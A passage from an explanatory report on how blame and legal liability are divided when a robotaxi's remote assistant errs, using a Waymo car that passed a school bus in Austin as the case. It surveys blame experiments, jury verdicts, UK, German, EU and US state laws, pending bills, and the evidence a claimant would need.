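The remote assistant in the Austin case had much less control than Vasquez. The assistant had no brake, had not been watching the road beforehand, and was answering a question from the software. Elish notes that Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, gave up on cars that hand control to a person in difficult situations because it couldn't make the handover safe. Remote assistance avoids a sudden handover, but one person's mistake can still send a car past a school bus.

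The worker may still have been careless. The NTSB reported that the morning was clear and dry. If the worker had a sharp picture of the bus and answered without looking properly, the criticism would be fair. Having a small role in a large system doesn't excuse doing it badly, just as a pharmacist who hands over the wrong pills isn't excused because it was a single mistake in a process other people designed.

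But a single wrong answer is weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose a worker answers 200 questions a shift, works 250 shifts a year, and gets one answer in 10,000 wrong. That excellent record would still include five wrong answers a year, and a company with 300 such workers should expect 1,500. The workers can do little to reduce this number, but the company can decide which questions need a second opinion.

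So far the Austin worker doesn't seem to have become a moral crumple zone. The NTSB didn't publish the worker's name, nobody got hurt, and the school district directed its complaints at Waymo. If the car had hit a child, the worker's one-word answer would have been a convenient explanation for Waymo, whose software had correctly stopped the car and sent the worker a question.

### How people divide the blame

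Experiments show how blame shifts as cars do more of the driving. In one, 396 people read about a manual, partly autonomous or fully autonomous car that hit a pedestrian. They rated how much they blamed the driver or user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, the manufacturer and the government. When the car was fully autonomous, they put little blame on its user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government.

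*Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?* (Young, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 250 people read about crashes where a partly automated car had suddenly required its driver to take over. They put most of the blame on the driver, even for crashes that the researchers argued no driver could reasonably have avoided.

*Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a more direct test of shared control by Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues. Participants read about a pedestrian killed by a car with two drivers, either of which could be a person or a machine. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether person or machine. If the person and the machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. This pattern would work against the Austin worker, who gave the wrong answer after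 the software failed to recognise the signals.

Other researchers have found the reverse. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, notes that Franklin and colleagues found more blame for automated drivers than for human ones in every situation they tested. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no difference in either direction. In their three studies, people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, whether or not it was human. In the third study, blaming one party more also meant blaming the other less. If that holds outside the laboratory, a company can reduce its own blame by drawing attention to a worker's mistake.

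How autonomous the machine seems may explain some of the disagreement. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines to human standards when the machines seem to act autonomously. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) tests this by swapping the roles of a person and an AI. In one version, the AI tells the person to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the person does so. In another, the AI tells the person only to make money, and the person decides to hack banks. The results fit earlier findings that people blame an AI less than a human or a company for the same decision, and the paper suggests that people see the AI as less autonomous.

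The way researchers ask about blame also limits what they can find. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) has participants judge an employee who assesses loan applications with either an AI or another employee. Participants set a slider from 0 to 100 between the two teammates to show whom the outcome mainly depended on, and do the same for responsibility and punishment. The slider can show how a participant divides blame between the teammates, but not whether the participant blames both severely. It also leaves out the employer who put the team together, which in a robotaxi case is the company.

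Real juries do consider whether the company is at fault. In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The driver had been reaching for a phone he had dropped. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Stewart and Gallegos (2025) observe in *What would I see in court?* that verdicts in such cases have gone both ways. They surveyed potential jurors partly to learn whether a manufacturer's advertising affects whom they blame.

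A small change in how jurors divide the blame can determine whether a victim is compensated at all. In Texas, people who are more than 50% responsible for their own injuries get no compensation. A pedestrian with $100,000 in losses would get $50,000 if the jury held her 50% responsible, and nothing if it held her 51% responsible. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* is partly about thresholds like this, which it calls liability cliffs. Software can't pay damages, so jurors who would like to give it a share of the fault have to give that share to somebody else, possibly the victim.

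### Whom the law makes answerable

Waymo has said on its help pages that the car is responsible for its own driving at all times. Koopman calls this nonsense, because a car isn't a legal person. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told the Senate that "the companies that develop and deploy AVs are the drivers". Legislators have differed on which people or companies should answer for a driverless car.

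| Law | Who answers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The authorised entity and the licensed operator | Passed in May 2024, with the main scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| German Road Traffic Act, as amended | The vehicle's keeper and a human "technical supervisor" | In force since July 2021 |
| California's AB 1777 | The manufacturer, which receives notices of traffic violations | In effect since July 2026 |
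| California's AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | In effect since January 2026 |
| EU's revised Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer of a defective product | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

In the UK, the *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or developer, must make sure that the car continues to drive safely and legally. If nobody in the car is responsible for it, a *licensed operator* must oversee the journey and deal with problems. Regulators can fine either company. A person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for the way an authorised car drives itself, but this wouldn't have protected Vasquez, because Uber's car was a prototype under test. Companies and their senior managers can be prosecuted for hiding or falsifying safety information, and the penalties are heavier if someone then dies. If the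 car injures somebody, a 2018 Act requires its insurer to pay first, and the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

German law gives the remote worker who oversees a self-driving vehicle the role of *technical supervisor*. The supervisor can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but must first assess the information the vehicle sends and approve a manoeuvre only if that information supports it. The *keeper*, usually the company that runs the vehicle, must pay up to €10 million per accident for injuries, even if nobody was at fault. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor.

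Police in California used to have nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law. Under AB 1777, an officer can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The notice doesn't carry a fine, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict or suspend the company's permit. For driverless testing, the department has required companies to train their remote operators and certify that the operators hold the right class of licence. It began revising its rules on remote staff in 2025.

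AB 316 stops a defendant from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, so companies can't use Matthias's gap as an excuse in court. They can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault.

The EU directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, even if they were careful. It treats software as a product and covers defects caused by later updates under the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer in a case like Austin's could argue that the car worked as designed and a person gave it the wrong answer, much as an aircraft manufacturer might blame a pilot. The injured person could respond that a car is defective if one wrong answer can make it pass a stopped school bus.

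Since 2017, Texas law has treated the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator when deciding whether it has broken a traffic law. But Koopman complained in early 2026 that Waymo had faced no visible consequences from the state, although a human driver with dozens of school bus violations would probably have lost his licence. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported in June on a newer Texas law, which now requires companies to get state authorisation to run driverless vehicles and lets the state suspend it. Before the report, one Waymo car had tried to go the wrong way in a car-pool lane and another had driven into flood water.

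### Bills about remote workers

No federal law specifically covers remote assistants. Senator Markey's office (2026) announced in March that he would soon introduce a bill on their location, qualifications and connection delays, but he doesn't appear to have done so yet.

The House bill that goes furthest, the BUILD America 250 Act, covers only commercial vehicles such as driverless trucks. It would require remote drivers and assistants who perform the driving task to hold a commercial driver's licence and to be in the United States or one of its territories, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. Koopman argues that telling a car the colour of a traffic light is part of driving. If he is right and Congress passes this wording, a worker who does this for a truck will need a commercial driver's licence.

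The bill would also give the manufacturer a human driver's duties while the truck drives itself. But it expressly leaves liability rules unchanged, so a jury would still decide who pays for a crash. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) reports a 62 to 2 vote on 22 May, which took place in committee, not in the full House as the headline implies.

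Local governments may act sooner. A revised bill in Washington, DC, would let the city's Department of For-Hire Vehicles limit remote operators' hours, set how many vehicles each may handle, and require them to hold a driver's licence (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*).

### The Austin case in Germany and California

The same events can have quite different consequences in Germany and California. Their traffic rules also differ. On a road with at least two lanes each way, like the one in Austin, California doesn't require oncoming drivers to stop for a school bus, and Germany lets them pass at walking pace. To compare only the rules on who is held responsible, we assume that both places required the Waymo car to stop, as Texas does.

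| What happened | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody got hurt | Waymo and the worker may both have to answer | Waymo can receive a notice, and the worker can't |
| The car injured a child, and the worker was careless | Waymo pays without proof of fault | Waymo normally pays if the child's lawyers prove carelessness |
| The car injured a child, and the worker was careful | Waymo still pays | The lawyers must prove another fault or a defective design |

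In Germany the worker might have broken a personal legal duty. The German statute is about approving manoeuvres, but the worker in Austin only answered a factual question from the software. A German court would have to decide whether answering "No" amounted to telling the car to go. If it didn't, a company could perhaps keep its workers outside these duties by having them answer factual questions instead of approving manoeuvres.

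The difference between German and Californian law matters to the child if the worker was careful but still erred, perhaps because the picture was too dark to show the signals. In Germany, Waymo would pay anyway as the vehicle's keeper. In California, the child's lawyers would have to show that Waymo was careless in some other way, such as by accepting one answer based on a dark picture, or that the car's design was defective. AB 316 wouldn't help them much. It would stop Waymo from arguing that its software had acted autonomously, but Waymo would more probably argue that the software had stopped correctly and a person had given it a wrong answer.

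If the child had run into the road without looking, a California jury could reduce her compensation after considering how careful a child of her age should be. German law would not reduce it for that if she was under ten.

California would be better for her in one respect, since it has no equivalent of Germany's €10 million limit. In Germany she could claim more only by proving that somebody was at fault.

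### The records a claimant would need

To prove carelessness or a defect, the child's lawyers would have to find out why the car went ahead. The most useful records would be:

- the picture the worker saw, with the times at which it arrived and the worker answered
- the software's own estimate of whether the signals were active, and the rule for combining it with the answer
- the worker's training, hours and workload that morning
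- Waymo's internal discussions of earlier school bus violations, and of the school district's request to keep its cars off the road.

Waymo presumably holds nearly all of these. The school district has video because cameras on its buses film vehicles that pass the stop arms. Koopman notes that reports of similar incidents in Atlanta depend on people happening to see them. Even a good video from a bus shows that the car passed but not what the worker saw.

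The NTSB can demand Waymo's records, but federal law keeps the agency's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of trials for damages. A claimant's lawyers can still use the facts NTSB investigators collect. They can also demand records from Waymo after they sue, which takes time and money.

A passenger might not get a public trial if she had accepted terms that require arbitration, which a child at a bus stop hasn't done. Smith told the Senate that arbitration over such crashes is often slanted towards developers and sometimes secret, according to Land Line's *Recent incidents in Texas show need for AV laws*.

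A defendant that holds the evidence may fail to produce it. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it couldn't find key data from the Key Largo crash. The victims' lawyers hired a hacker, who recovered data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent Tesla a record of the crash within minutes. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. A robotaxi crash victim would have less chance of recovering such data, because the company owns the car and the remote worker's screen may be in another country.

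Germany tries to prevent this problem by requiring the keeper to record, among other things, each time a supervisor approves a manoeuvre, the commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside, and the delay on the connection. An injured person can demand the data she needs for her claim. Under the EU directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

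Two federal bills in the United States would require companies to report crashes, but neither would require them to report a worker's wrong answer about a school bus, like the one in Austin, unless the vehicle then crashed. According to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026), the SELF DRIVE Act would require a company to report a crash to a national database if, for example, someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the car hit a pedestrian. States could not demand the same crash data directly from the company. The BUILD America 250 Act would require companies to report truck crashes under similar conditions.
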